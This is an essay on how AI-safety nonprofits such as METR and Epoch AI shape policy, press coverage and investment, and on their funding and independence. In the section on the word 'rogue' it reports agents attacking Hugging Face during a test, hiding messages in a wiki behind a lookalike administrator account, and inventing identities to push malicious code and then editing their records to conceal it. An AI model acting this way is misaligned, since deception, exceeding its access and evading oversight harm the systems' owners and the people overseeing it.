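Politicians and campaigners used METR's evidence, but they had probably also helped METR to get it. By the time METR went to OpenAI's offices, advocacy groups had written to the White House and Congress, a House subcommittee had asked OpenAI for a briefing, and a group of state attorneys general had told the company to preserve its records. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* describes OpenAI's invitation to METR as a response to that pressure.

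Without METR, senators would have had to rely on OpenAI's account of how its agents had behaved and why. They would still have known about the attack, since OpenAI and Hugging Face had both disclosed it. METR's effect on legislation is harder to judge. Sanders and Casar might well have introduced the same bill based on OpenAI's account alone. The bill faced long odds in the Republican-controlled Congress, so in September there was no federal decision to credit to anyone.

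## What journalists, investors and the public take from it

METR's time-horizon chart has spread more widely than almost anything else these nonprofits have published. It supports the fairly narrow claim that the length of the software tasks AI agents complete half the time has been growing exponentially, but people who share it usually claim more.

### In the newspapers

In April 2026 Kevin Roose of the New York Times spent an afternoon at METR's office. His article, which The Star republished, compares the chart to a Rorschach test. Optimists take it as proof that machines will soon do most skilled work, while people who fear AI take it as a sign that the apocalypse is near. Roose wrote that the chart doesn't measure how many jobs AI could replace or how likely a takeover is, and he quoted one of the chart's harshest critics.

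But the article never mentions the 50% success rate. It presents the main question as how long an agent can work before getting stuck, and it says an agent could complete the tasks "reliably", though a tool that fails half the time isn't reliable in any ordinary sense. *Empiricists vs Extrapolators*, from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), also refers to tasks that AI can "reliably perform".

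A Sky News report, published by Coast FM as *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026), explained the success rate properly, noting that a business wouldn't last long if it handed its operations to an AI that failed half the time. But it also said AI was getting "twice as good" every seven months. Doubling the horizon improves performance on any one task by much less than that. For a model with a four-hour horizon and a typical curve, it would raise the chance of finishing a four-hour task from 50% to about 65%.

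Both articles also included the personal views of METR's staff. Joel Becker told Sky News that he had stopped paying into a pension since understanding the trend. Others gave Roose odds ranging from under 1% to around 10% that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems, would begin in 2026. These opinions are newsworthy, but they don't follow from the chart, and a reader who sees them beside it could easily mistake them for part of the measurement.

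Becker also acknowledged the chart's weakness, saying METR was "increasingly nervous" about its measurements because the range of plausible values for Claude Opus 4.6 was so wide. Sky News overstated this uncertainty when it concluded that progress "could just as easily be slowing down". The bottom of the range, 5.3 hours, was about level with METR's estimate for the previous model, so a standstill was barely possible, but nearly all of the range lay above that estimate.

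In a September 2025 Atlantic article suggesting that AI was a financial bubble, Rogé Karma relied mainly on a different METR study. In that 2025 trial, METR randomly assigned experienced programmers to work with or without AI tools. The programmers thought the tools had made them about 20% faster, but they were 19% slower. Inside View (2025) quotes Karma's claim that the promise of distant productivity gains was propping up the entire American economy.

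By spring 2026 Karma, in *So, About That AI Bubble*, had changed his mind. METR had repeated the trial with newer tools and found a speed-up, which he gave as almost 20%, the top of METR's range of estimates. According to the article's text on Ubirata Online, he also relied on a shortage of chips and on Anthropic's annualized revenue, which had risen from $14 billion to $30 billion in two months.

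Still, a trial of how fast some programmers work is weak evidence of whether investors are paying too much for data centres. People used it in that debate partly because they had so little else. The journalist Derek Thompson and his co-author, writing in the newsletter Understanding AI, compared the bubble debate to a board game with very few pieces, one of them METR's study of task lengths. Thompson (2026) later wrote in *The Most Important Chart in AI Is Also the Most Misunderstood* that a metric that becomes a meme "gains in popularity what it loses in precision".

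### Sequoia's investment case

The venture capital firm Sequoia made the longest-range forecast from the chart. In January 2026 its essay for company founders, *2026*, declared that artificial general intelligence had arrived in the form of agents that can "figure things out". It called these agents' performance the "one exponential curve to bet on" and cited METR's doubling time of about seven months. It extended that trend to forecast that agents would reliably do a day of expert work by 2028, a year of it by 2034 and a century of it by 2037.

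The arithmetic is roughly right. Sequoia thought agents could already work reliably for about 30 minutes, which was close to METR's horizons at an 80% success rate. Going from 30 minutes to an eight-hour day takes four doublings. Reaching a working year of 2,000 hours takes about 12, and a working century nearly 19. But the dates depend heavily on the doubling time. The table below starts from Sequoia's 30 minutes and compares its seven-month doubling time, the faster pace METR estimated that January for models since 2023, and an invented slowdown.

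| Doubling time | A day of work | A year of work | A century of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 months | Mid-2027 | Spring 2030 | Autumn 2032 |
| 7 months | Spring 2028 | End of 2032 | Late 2036 |
| 10 months | Spring 2029 | End of 2035 | Mid-2041 |

The first column covers two years and the last covers nearly nine. METR's longest tasks at the time took about 30 hours, so most of the 19 doublings are beyond the range it had tested.

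Sequoia's idea of a century of work also differs from METR's. One of its examples is every customer support ticket ever filed, "finally mined for signal". Most of that is the same short job repeated, which METR wouldn't count as a long task. Many copies of an agent with a one-hour horizon could do it now. Making the whole US tax code coherent, another of Sequoia's examples, is a better example of a long task because a change in one part affects the others.

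Later evidence makes the forecast look too cautious by one measure and too bold by another. According to the account Faisal relays, by November the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If horizons at 80% reliability are still four to six times shorter than that, they would be seven to ten hours, so agents may have already reached Sequoia's 2028 milestone. But Naam's figures for real work inside OpenAI and Google were below even Sequoia's starting point of 30 minutes.

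Sequoia illustrated its case with an agent that spends 31 minutes searching for someone to lead a start-up's relations with developers and settles on one candidate. No computer can check whether she was the right choice. In METR's November tests, models were weakest at this sort of judgment, so investors have less reason to rely on the chart when investing in agents that recruit or negotiate than when investing in agents that program.

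### Does measuring AI speed it up?

Some people in AI safety think that uses like Sequoia's make the chart harmful. One of them, who wrote a task for METR's own collection, argues that the chart helps safety researchers plan but also helps investors and AI companies, who can act on it faster than the public can. The critic adds that people who use AI every day already have a fair idea of what it can do, and that the chart gives them no new way to influence it. On this view, if a venture firm as prominent as Sequoia treats a safety group's measurement as its best reason to invest, any benefit to safety would have to be large to make up for that.

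The argument also draws on Moore's law, the 1965 prediction by Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling. Moore said in 2000 that it had become partly self-fulfilling. Chip companies knew they would fall behind if they didn't keep up with the curve, so they all invested enough to do so. METR's chart could work the same way, and Roose reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have fought to outdo each other's scores. The critic would prefer measurements that imply what companies ought to do, such as tests of how easily people can monitor a model's behaviour, because companies can compete on those without making AI more dangerous.

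One reply is that the trend began before the chart was published. METR published the chart in March 2025, but the trend it shows includes models from as early as 2019, whose makers couldn't have been aiming at it. The faster growth that METR later found began in 2024, also before publication. This is strong evidence that the chart didn't create the trend, though it could still have helped to sustain it.

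Governments also use the information, as the critic concedes. AI companies test their own models constantly, so they learn little about those models from METR. Outsiders, including investors, learn the most, but investors have plenty of other signals. Karma changed his mind about the bubble without mentioning the time-horizon chart.

Claims that METR influenced investors should meet the same standard as claims that a nonprofit influenced a law, which need evidence that officials would otherwise have acted differently. Sequoia's essay shows that investors cite METR, but not that Sequoia funded anything it would otherwise have turned down. Roose was joking when he said the chart may be holding up the global stock market, but he had a serious point, and Sky News also wrote of markets moving on small changes in AI assessments. Researchers could test this by comparing how much share prices change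 right after METR publishes a result with how much they change on ordinary days. Until someone does, the most likely answer is that the chart has made investors slightly more enthusiastic and has hardly affected the companies' plans.

### What makes the risks hard to explain

Nobody can check forecasts of an AI takeover against past outcomes, as weather forecasters can with rain, because there has never been a takeover. After investigating the Hugging Face attack, METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote that, compared with the cheating of six months earlier, it felt "more than 50%" of the way to a full AI takeover. She meant that agents had become much more ambitious, deceptive and cooperative, but a hurried reader could mistake the figure for a probability and conclude that she thought a takeover more likely than not.

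Readers can also underestimate exponential growth. Suppose a time horizon is one hour and doubles every seven months. Someone who expects it to gain an hour every seven months would predict about eight hours after four years, but doubling gives about 116.

Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, found that people mistakenly treated the exponential growth of COVID-19 as largely linear. *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures* describes their three online experiments. In mid-March 2020, the researchers told Americans how many people had the virus and how fast the number was doubling, then asked them to estimate the figures for the days before and the next 15 days. When participants worked through the calculation in smaller steps, they made smaller errors and supported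 social distancing more. However, according to *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, teaching has partly reduced the error in some studies and had almost no effect in others.

The lesson may not carry over to AI. An epidemic grows exponentially because each infected person infects others, and it slows when the virus runs out of people to infect. AI progress depends on money, chips and research, and nobody has a comparable theory of when it should slow. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, a reply to alarm over METR's chart, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that few exponential processes last and that energy or chips might run short.

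FAI says people keep underestimating AI because of "exponential blindness." Its example is a University of Pennsylvania preprint arguing that METR's curve was about to flatten. On the same day, OpenAI and Anthropic released models that kept to the trend. FAI is right that the curve hadn't flattened yet, but two more data points don't rule out a later plateau.

Experts also make mistakes for reasons other than assuming linear growth. Cotra's January forecast of time horizons assumed exponential growth but soon looked too low because the horizons began doubling faster.

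A single score also hides uneven ability. A model that is excellent at programming but poor at judging ideas gets one time horizon, and readers naturally assume it is equally good at everything. In November, Faisal and Newsroom America handled this rather well, with headlines that paired the models' progress on checkable work with their failures of judgment. The title of METR's own post, by Kinniment and colleagues, left out the failures.

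### The dispute over "rogue"

Headlines used the term "rogue" for AI agents throughout the summer of 2026. That September, in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody 2026), the technology writer Glyn Moody called it an unhelpful anthropomorphism that is "great for clickbait headlines" but obscures important issues.

The Hugging Face case supports him. A rogue employee has usually decided to betray an employer, whereas OpenAI was testing its agents on systems it had failed to isolate, and many of the test's tasks were impossible. "Rogue AI attacks company" leaves out the people who made those choices, and it might encourage a legislator to think about the machine's character instead of the more useful question of who should have stopped it.

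Moody had trouble avoiding human language himself, and conceded that it was hard to see what other words would work. He describes an incident in which OpenAI agents used an old German-language wiki as a message board and created an account with almost the same name as an administrator's, replacing one letter with its Cyrillic lookalike. In another, an agent that Britain's AI Security Institute was testing invented several identities to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public project. When someone challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. At Hugging Face, agents pressed one another to risk failing their own tasks so that the group could learn something.

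That concession gives one reason to use "rogue". Terms such as "malfunction" or "containment failure" suggest a mechanical fault and would leave readers unprepared for an agent that hides what it has done. "Rogue" also need not imply a motive, as when sailors call an unexpectedly huge wave a rogue wave. METR's "rogue deployment" similarly means agents running without human knowledge or permission, which investigators can establish from computer logs without deciding whether the agents wanted anything.

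"Rogue" is therefore a better description of a situation than of a character. In any case, "OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test" is a better headline than one about rogue AI because it includes the company's name.

### Do warnings of extinction crowd out other worries?

In 2023 *Nature*'s editors wanted people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday while AI was already causing harm, and a Washington Post article quoted critics who thought campaigners were obsessed with one kind of catastrophe. *Big bang, low bar* discusses both. If talk of extinction leaves people less concerned about present harms, a group like the Center for AI Safety does damage even when its warnings are sincere.

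Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's threat to humanity, its present harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the headlines would differ only in content.

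The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed average answers compared with the control group. The researchers tested many hypotheses, so some results would look significant by chance. The verdicts account for this.

| What people rated | Scale | First study | Second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28, significant | not asked | +0.25, significant |
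| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18, significant | not asked | +0.12, not significant |
| Impact of immediate harms | 1 to 10 | not asked | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1 to 10 | not asked | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |

An increase of 0.28 is equivalent to 28 people in every hundred moving up one point while the rest did not change. So five headlines changed views of extinction risk slightly and did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. The only result that supported the critics, the drop of 0.42, did not recur in the larger third study.

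This is good evidence about individuals, but it doesn't settle the argument about institutions. A person can worry about two things at once more easily than a newspaper can fit both on its front page or a committee can find time for hearings on both. The experiments also measured opinions right after people read the headlines, so they can't show whether the effect lasted a week. How long an effect lasts also matters for a demonstration by CivAI or a scenario like *AI 2027*.

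### Admitting uncertainty

METR and Epoch AI publish ranges with many of their estimates, but headlines usually drop them. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) found that stating uncertainty as numbers does little to reduce readers' trust in a source, so editors have little reason to leave the ranges out for fear of losing that trust.

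Four online experiments included 4,249 people in total. In the first, 1,122 people read about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only a figure, some saw it with a range, and some with a sentence saying it might be somewhat higher or lower. Average trust in the number was 4.52 for the figure alone, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the sentence.

Across all four experiments, a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, and an explicit verbal warning lowered it by 0.55. (A standard deviation measures how much individual answers typically vary, and researchers often call 0.2 a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.) Trust in the people behind the number fell by a negligible 0.03 with a range and by 0.21 with a verbal warning.

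The researchers then tried it on the live BBC News website, where 1,531 readers of an article about unemployment answered questions. Adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to the rate of 3.9% made the figure seem slightly less certain but had no significant effect on trust. Writing only "an estimated 3.9%" didn't significantly change even how certain the figure seemed. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, repeated the test with COVID-19 figures and 10,519 people. A range may have slightly lowered trust in the number, but it had no effect on trust in the source.

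METR's ranges are much wider than the BBC's, but van der Bles and colleagues tested one that was proportionally about as wide as METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6. They told people that unemployment had fallen by 116,000, with a range from 17,000 to 215,000, so the top was nearly 13 times the bottom. Trust didn't fall significantly when people saw the range next to the central figure, but it did when they saw the range alone or the figure followed by "±99,000". A newspaper can therefore probably print "about 12 hours (range 5.3 to 66)" without losing readers' trust.

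But most of the doubts about METR's chart can't be expressed as a range. They concern whether the tasks resemble real work and whether the human times are right, so METR has to explain them in words. Van der Bles and colleagues studied uncertainty about figures themselves and left doubts about the quality of the evidence for later research. If METR's explanations affect readers as the verbal warnings in that study did, being candid about its method will reduce their trust in METR. It should still be candid, since some of that lost trust is a reasonable response to weak evidence.

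### Awareness, understanding and support

Knowing about a risk, understanding it and wanting a law to address it are different things. The Alliance for Secure AI, a 501(c)(3) charity in Washington, began in 2025 by trying to raise awareness. In June that year it launched an advertising campaign costing at least $100,000. The ads featured warnings about advanced AI from both parties, with messages tailored to different political audiences. The charity's founder, Brendan Steinhauser, was an early organiser of the conservative Tea Party movement and has run campaigns for several Republicans in Congress.

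Tailoring a message to its audience can be honest, because a conservative parent and a trade unionist may have different good reasons to worry about the same technology. It becomes a problem if the advertisements make contradictory factual claims, which are harder to notice when each audience sees only its own version. METR and Epoch AI each publish one set of findings for everybody, which makes the findings less persuasive but easier to check.

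The Alliance also does much more than raise awareness. It opposed attempts to block state AI laws, and in June 2026 it called on Congress to set minimum federal rules that states could exceed. In November it joined other nonprofits in suing leading AI companies to stop them from developing new models. Its website JobLoss.ai had counted more than 125,000 jobs lost to AI by June. This running total can only go up, and it doesn't account for jobs that AI created or separate out losses that would have happened anyway.

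To find out whether the campaign changed anyone's mind, the Alliance could run the advertisements in some randomly chosen districts first and poll people there and elsewhere some weeks later. The campaign's cost and reach wouldn't show this.

A German study suggests why political targeting might work. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) analysed a nationally representative survey from 2023 by mapping which answers helped to predict others. People who looked for information about AI were more likely to know about the EU's planned rules. Support for legal requirements, however, was strongly linked to political alignment and to whether people thought existing policy was adequate. These are correlations, but they suggest that better-informed people won't automatically want more regulation.

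Survey results also depend on the question. Participants in Hoes and Gilardi's third experiment thought AI was much less likely to cause an existential catastrophe than to cause immediate harm, but they rated the impact of the two about equally. They were members of an online panel balanced for politics and gender, and they answered in June 2024, two years before the attack on Hugging Face, so their exact ratings may not match the country's now.

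*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey study covering several countries, asked whether AI "presents an opportunity or a risk to human society", on a scale from 1 (always an opportunity) to 7 (always a risk). Someone who expects AI to cure cancer but fears it could kill everyone might answer 4, and so might someone who thinks it will hardly matter. A campaigner who quoted the average as the level of public fear would be combining these two very different groups.

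The BBC readers also trusted the statisticians behind the unemployment figures (5.28 out of 7) more than the journalist (4.61). If the same gap exists for AI, METR's staff may be more convincing in their own words than in a reporter's. But the statisticians were officials who weren't campaigning for anything, and readers might not trust a nonprofit that recommends policies as much.

The questions on policy need the most care. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* also asked how far people agreed that "AI requires regulation". People could agree without giving anything up, and the same answer could come from someone who wants labels on deepfakes and someone who wants to ban superintelligence. Another of its questions asked whether people's own country should work with others on global problems even if this reduced its sovereignty. A legislator would learn much more about what voters would put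 up with from a question about AI laws that included a similar tradeoff, such as whether people would accept a later cure for a disease in return for a year of safety testing.

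## Who pays, and how independent the organisations are

How far readers should trust a nonprofit's findings depends partly on who paid for them. American charities must report their large donors to the tax authorities, but most don't have to name them publicly, so outsiders rely mainly on what the groups choose to publish.

### Epoch AI's accounts

Epoch AI publishes more than most. It names the donors who have given it $70,000 or more, almost always with amounts.

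| Donor | Total listed | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $47,845,707 | Nine grants since June 2022, including $22,732,096 in October 2026 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $646,000 | Two grants in 2026 |
| Jaan Tallinn | $600,000 | General support |
| Likith Govindaiah | $400,000 | General support |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | $200,000 | Pilot for a new benchmark |
| Sentinel Bio | $165,000 | Tracking biological AI models |
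| Girish Sastry | $100,000 | Robotics research |
| Carl Shulman | $100,000 | General support |
| Schmidt Sciences | Not given | Pilot for a set of open maths problems |
| Total | $50,056,707 | |

Coefficient Giving therefore supplied 95.6% of the listed money. This grantmaker, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, mainly gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The October grant equals more than four years of Epoch AI's spending at its 2025 rate, but leaving it out lowers the share only to 92%. The missing Schmidt Sciences figure probably doesn't matter much either, since it would have to be nearly $10 million to bring the share below 80%.

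Only about $3.4 million of Coefficient's money for Epoch AI has a stated purpose, mostly tracking data centres. A funder that pays for general running costs has less say over individual projects than one that commissions them. Still, Epoch AI would have to replace nearly all its large donations if Coefficient stopped giving, and its staff must know that.

Epoch AI also does paid work, which makes Coefficient's share of its total income somewhat smaller, but it doesn't publish what clients pay. It has evaluated models for Google DeepMind and xAI, run a small benchmark pilot for Anthropic, and done several projects for OpenAI. Its clients also include the hedge fund Bridgewater and an investment arm of Sequoia, the venture capital firm that built its forecast on METR's chart. Epoch AI aims to charge at least what industry consultants do, so that donors don't subsidise its clients. Before taking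 on a project, it asks whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it can publish.

Epoch AI also invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks, within a diversified portfolio. It reasons that the gains would give it more money when its work matters most. That makes sense as a hedge, but it also means Epoch AI would profit from a boom that its own charts might encourage. The temptation is probably slight, because a group this small is unlikely to move the price of a large chip company. Readers could better judge the conflict of interest if Epoch AI published the size of its holdings.

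### The FrontierMath episode

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that Epoch AI announced in November 2024. Its problems are unpublished and typically take a specialist hours and sometimes days. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved 25.2% of them, compared with a previous best of 2%, and used the result in its marketing.

In January 2025, Epoch AI described its arrangement with OpenAI in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. The investor Nat Friedman had funded a pilot. Epoch AI then approached several potential funders, and OpenAI commissioned 300 problems. OpenAI owned all 300 and had access to every problem and solution except the solutions to a held-out set of 50, which Epoch AI was still preparing. Under the contract, Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement. It asked before the November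 launch but got permission only shortly before the o3 announcement. When it then named OpenAI as a partner, it didn't explain who owned the problems or who could see them.

The mathematicians who wrote the problems had more reason to complain than the public did. The contract did not prevent Epoch AI from telling them that an AI company was the sponsor, yet many didn't know. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* cites a LessWrong post saying that the more than 60 contributors still didn't know after the o3 announcement, and that most believed only Epoch AI would use their work. Co-founder Tamay Besiroglu admitted that Epoch AI had made mistakes. The organisation promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to tell the public from the outset.

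A company that has the answers to a test could train a model on them, even by accident. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports a rough check for this on a later OpenAI model, using the held-out problems. Tiers 1 to 3 are the easier problems, and Tier 4 is research-level mathematics.

| Problems | Solutions OpenAI had | GPT-5.4 Pro's score on those | Held out from OpenAI | GPT-5.4 Pro's score on those |
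|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 to 3 | 237 | 52% | 53 | 42% |
| Tier 4 | 28 | 25% | 20 | 55% |

The two gaps point in opposite directions, and Epoch AI found neither statistically significant. With both comparisons combined, the model solved about 49% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 45% of the rest. If it had memorised the answers, the first figure should be far higher. But 73 held-out problems are too few to reveal an advantage of several points, and the result doesn't rule out that o3, an older model tested before the held-out set was ready, benefited from OpenAI's access. OpenAI also keeps an advantage over its competitors because it can study most of the problems to see what kinds of mathematics its models are bad at.

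On 11 May 2026 Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The share was higher after human checks. In June Epoch AI corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, a total of 42%, according to the changelog in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Epoch AI lists OpenAI as the client for a "FrontierMath Data Audit" that year, presumably the same review.

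The errors probably affected published scores more than OpenAI's access did. If the official answer to a problem was wrong, a model that solved it correctly got no credit, so some of the older scores were too low. Epoch AI has kept all but 12 of the problems secret, which stops companies from training on them but also stopped outside mathematicians from noticing the mistakes.

The wrong answers in the official solutions could help settle the old suspicion. A model that repeatedly gave the same wrong answers, on problems where those mistakes were hard to make independently, would almost certainly have seen the solutions. But only people with access to the hidden problems could check for this.

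### METR's rules and free tokens

METR is stricter about company money. It takes none from AI companies and refuses donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of the frontier companies. The rule on employees is newer. METR's founder, Barnes, once wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to donations from them, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and supplied less than half its funding. She added that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". Refusing these donations probably costs METR a lot, because many of the people who worry most about AI work at the companies building it and own shares in them.

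METR's first grant on an institutional scale came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative at TED. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced the award, which METR shared with the research institute RAND. PulseAugur's *METR and RAND receive $38M from Audacious Project for AI safety evaluations* puts METR's part at about $17 million. METR's other supporters include the Packard Foundation, Pew, people at the trading firm Jane Street and Britain's AI Security Institute, and it earns a little from a contract with the EU's AI Office. This list is much more varied than Epoch AI's, but METR's about page gives no amounts, so readers can't calculate any donor's share.

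METR accepts "significant free tokens" from AI companies, meaning free use of their models. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), the newsletter writer SE Gyges objects that tokens are the main thing these companies sell, so accepting them is hardly different from accepting cash. That seems too strong for tokens METR uses to test the company's own models, since METR wouldn't become more independent by paying Anthropic for the chance to test Claude. But METR also uses free tokens for its general research and engineering, and those are a subsidy. It could publish what they would have cost at normal prices.

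### The Future of Life Institute's fortune and CivAI's donors

The Future of Life Institute had an endowment of $665.8 million in 2021, nearly all of it cryptocurrency from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. Spending 4% of that a year would come to about $27 million, more than five times what Epoch AI spent in 2025. The 2021 figure is not a reliable estimate of what the institute has now, because cryptocurrency prices are volatile and the institute makes grants.

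An organisation with that much money doesn't need a company's access or next year's grant. In July the institute's panel gave xAI an F, although xAI's founder, Elon Musk, had donated $10 million to the institute in 2015. But a rich organisation is also harder for outsiders to restrain, because no donor can threaten to leave if its work gets worse. The institute also has a possible conflict of interest. Jaan Tallinn, one of its founders, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Anthropic ranks first in the institute's index. Outside experts do the grading, so favouritism is unlikely, but readers should know about the connection.

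CivAI's fundraising page on Every.org names only one individual donor and doesn't show who pays for most of CivAI's work. This gap matters more now that CivAI has begun to argue for particular policies.

### Staff who change sides

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team at the end of August 2026 and announced in September that he was joining METR. Josh Engels came from Google at about the same time, and METR now lists both among its technical staff. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) wrote that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety. He doubted that governments would be willing to slow AI down while nobody outside the companies could see what was happening, and wanted to show that independent checks were possible.

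People like Benton know where to look inside a company and which reassurances to distrust. They also have friends there, and often strong opinions. Benton wrote that "humanity may not survive this transition". Someone who believes that might read ambiguous evidence as more alarming than it is, whereas METR's critics usually worry about the opposite bias.

Those critics have better examples. Tom Cunningham, who found the weakness in METR's timings of long tasks, worked at OpenAI before contributing to the Frontier Risk Report, which assessed OpenAI. METR also disclosed that one of the people assessing Anthropic's research this autumn had been in talks with Anthropic about a job.

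The evaluators' own standard, from a group of twelve organisations called the AI Evaluator Forum, wouldn't have required them to report either fact. Joe Bak-Coleman, a social scientist, examines the standard in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026). On its checklist, evaluators report only whether they are working for the company at the time of the evaluation, so METR could truthfully answer "No". Bak-Coleman notes that the scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors about interests from the previous four years. The standard is about 19 pages long, compared with about one page for the medical editors' equivalent.

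A better test, from METR's own policy, is whether "a reasonable person not affiliated with METR" would trust the assessment materially less if they knew everything. Many reasonable people would trust it less if they knew that one of its authors might soon work for Anthropic. METR deserves credit for disclosing the job talks, but disclosure helps less when Anthropic has redacted most of the evidence, because readers who can't check the reasoning can't judge whether the talks affected it. Moving that person to another project would have been safer.

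### Do a few donors set the agenda?

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) describes a circle in which billionaires invest in AI companies and give to charities, the charities set up groups that evaluate the companies, and people move freely among the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks how the public would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and the evaluators called themselves "Cleaner Futures".

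Coefficient Giving is the main example. Its largest funders have invested in Anthropic, and its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, works there and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges adds that METR recently received $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient had funded. Gyges suspects that everyone involved expected the money to go to METR, but admits to having no proof.

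Bak-Coleman expects people to reply that some of these billionaires have moved their shares into charitable vehicles. That means they won't personally get richer from those shares. But if the shares fund grants, a rise in Anthropic's value means more money for the nonprofits that study it, so the conflict of interest passes to them.

A second complaint is that donors who fear an AI catastrophe will pay for evidence that supports their fear. But the nonprofits have also published results that didn't suit such donors. METR's 2025 trial found that AI slowed experienced programmers down, and Epoch AI published the one measure that showed no acceleration in AI progress alongside the three that did. These examples make it hard to argue that donors dictate the findings.

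Donors have much more influence over which questions the organisations study. Coefficient funds a tracker of giant data centres. An equally large donor concerned mainly with tenants rejected by faulty software would probably have funded a different database, and legislators would now know more about tenants and less about chips. This can happen without anyone behaving badly. More donors would help only if some of them had different concerns, and much of Epoch AI's remaining money comes from people who share Coefficient's. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, for instance, mostly gives away Tallinn's money.

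### Does access soften the findings?

METR has acknowledged that its need for access affected how it drafted reports and negotiated redactions. Gyges thinks the problem is more fundamental. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges replies that bank supervisors work for the government and have legal authority, whereas METR has about 35 people, many with friends at AI companies, and Anthropic can take away any authority METR has.

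Gyges is right about the comparison with banks, but calling it a "malicious lie" goes too far, because a company can honestly offer something weaker than regulation when no regulation exists. METR has also acted independently of Anthropic. In May it judged Anthropic's case on automated research inadequate, and in November it concluded that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed one of the company's own warning thresholds. Anthropic has since given METR more access.

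But these are only the findings METR decided to publish, and a company can withdraw from some assessments without readers finding out. The published criticism shows that METR is willing to annoy Anthropic, though perhaps not how much.

Being paid by the company it evaluates would put another pressure on an evaluator. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it from inside. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic itself thought money from a common pool or from government would be better. METR avoids this conflict of interest by funding its evaluations with donations, but few organisations could afford to do the same.

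### Do warnings advertise the product?

Some sceptics think warnings that AI could cause human extinction are a kind of advertising, because they make the technology seem very powerful. On this view, nonprofits that publish alarming findings give AI companies free publicity.

Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, insisted that the fear of extinction among people building AI was "not a marketing stunt". He thought that executives, if anything, sounded calmer in public than in private. Evan Hubinger, who leads some of Anthropic's safety research, publicly agreed with him. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon left two months before his shares in the company would have vested, so he no longer stood to gain from raising its value.

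This is strong evidence that Coxon was sincere, but not that he was right. It also doesn't show how his warning affected investors, who may care more about whether AI is powerful than about why someone is afraid of it. METR published its assessment of Anthropic on 5 November, two weeks before the company's shares began trading. Research going about twice as fast is a reason to slow down for someone worried about loss of control, but it is also a reason for an investor to buy shares.

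The sceptics are probably right that warnings can help to sell AI, but wrong to disbelieve the warnings for that reason. METR can't stop investors from liking its findings. It could avoid publishing in the weeks before a share sale, but then it would be withholding information from investors and the public just when many people wanted it.

### Subpoenas and campaign money

Opponents can also use questions about funding to attack nonprofits. In 2025, while fighting a lawsuit from Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, including Encode, The Midas Project and the Future of Life Institute. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said that a sheriff's deputy had brought a subpoena to his home, and that OpenAI wanted his private messages about SB 53, the California safety bill. OpenAI said it was trying to find out whether Musk was behind its critics.

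It is fair to ask whether a rival pays a company's critics, but messages about a state bill are much harder to connect with Musk's lawsuit. Legal fees are also a far heavier burden for a small nonprofit than for OpenAI. METR and Epoch AI weren't among the known recipients, which suggests that campaigning exposes a group to more legal trouble than measuring AI does. That risk also gives groups with few lawyers a reason to avoid controversial bills.

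The industry's campaign spending far exceeds all of this funding. Leading the Future, a network of political action committees that wants lighter regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. That is about twice the total on Epoch AI's list of donations since 2022.

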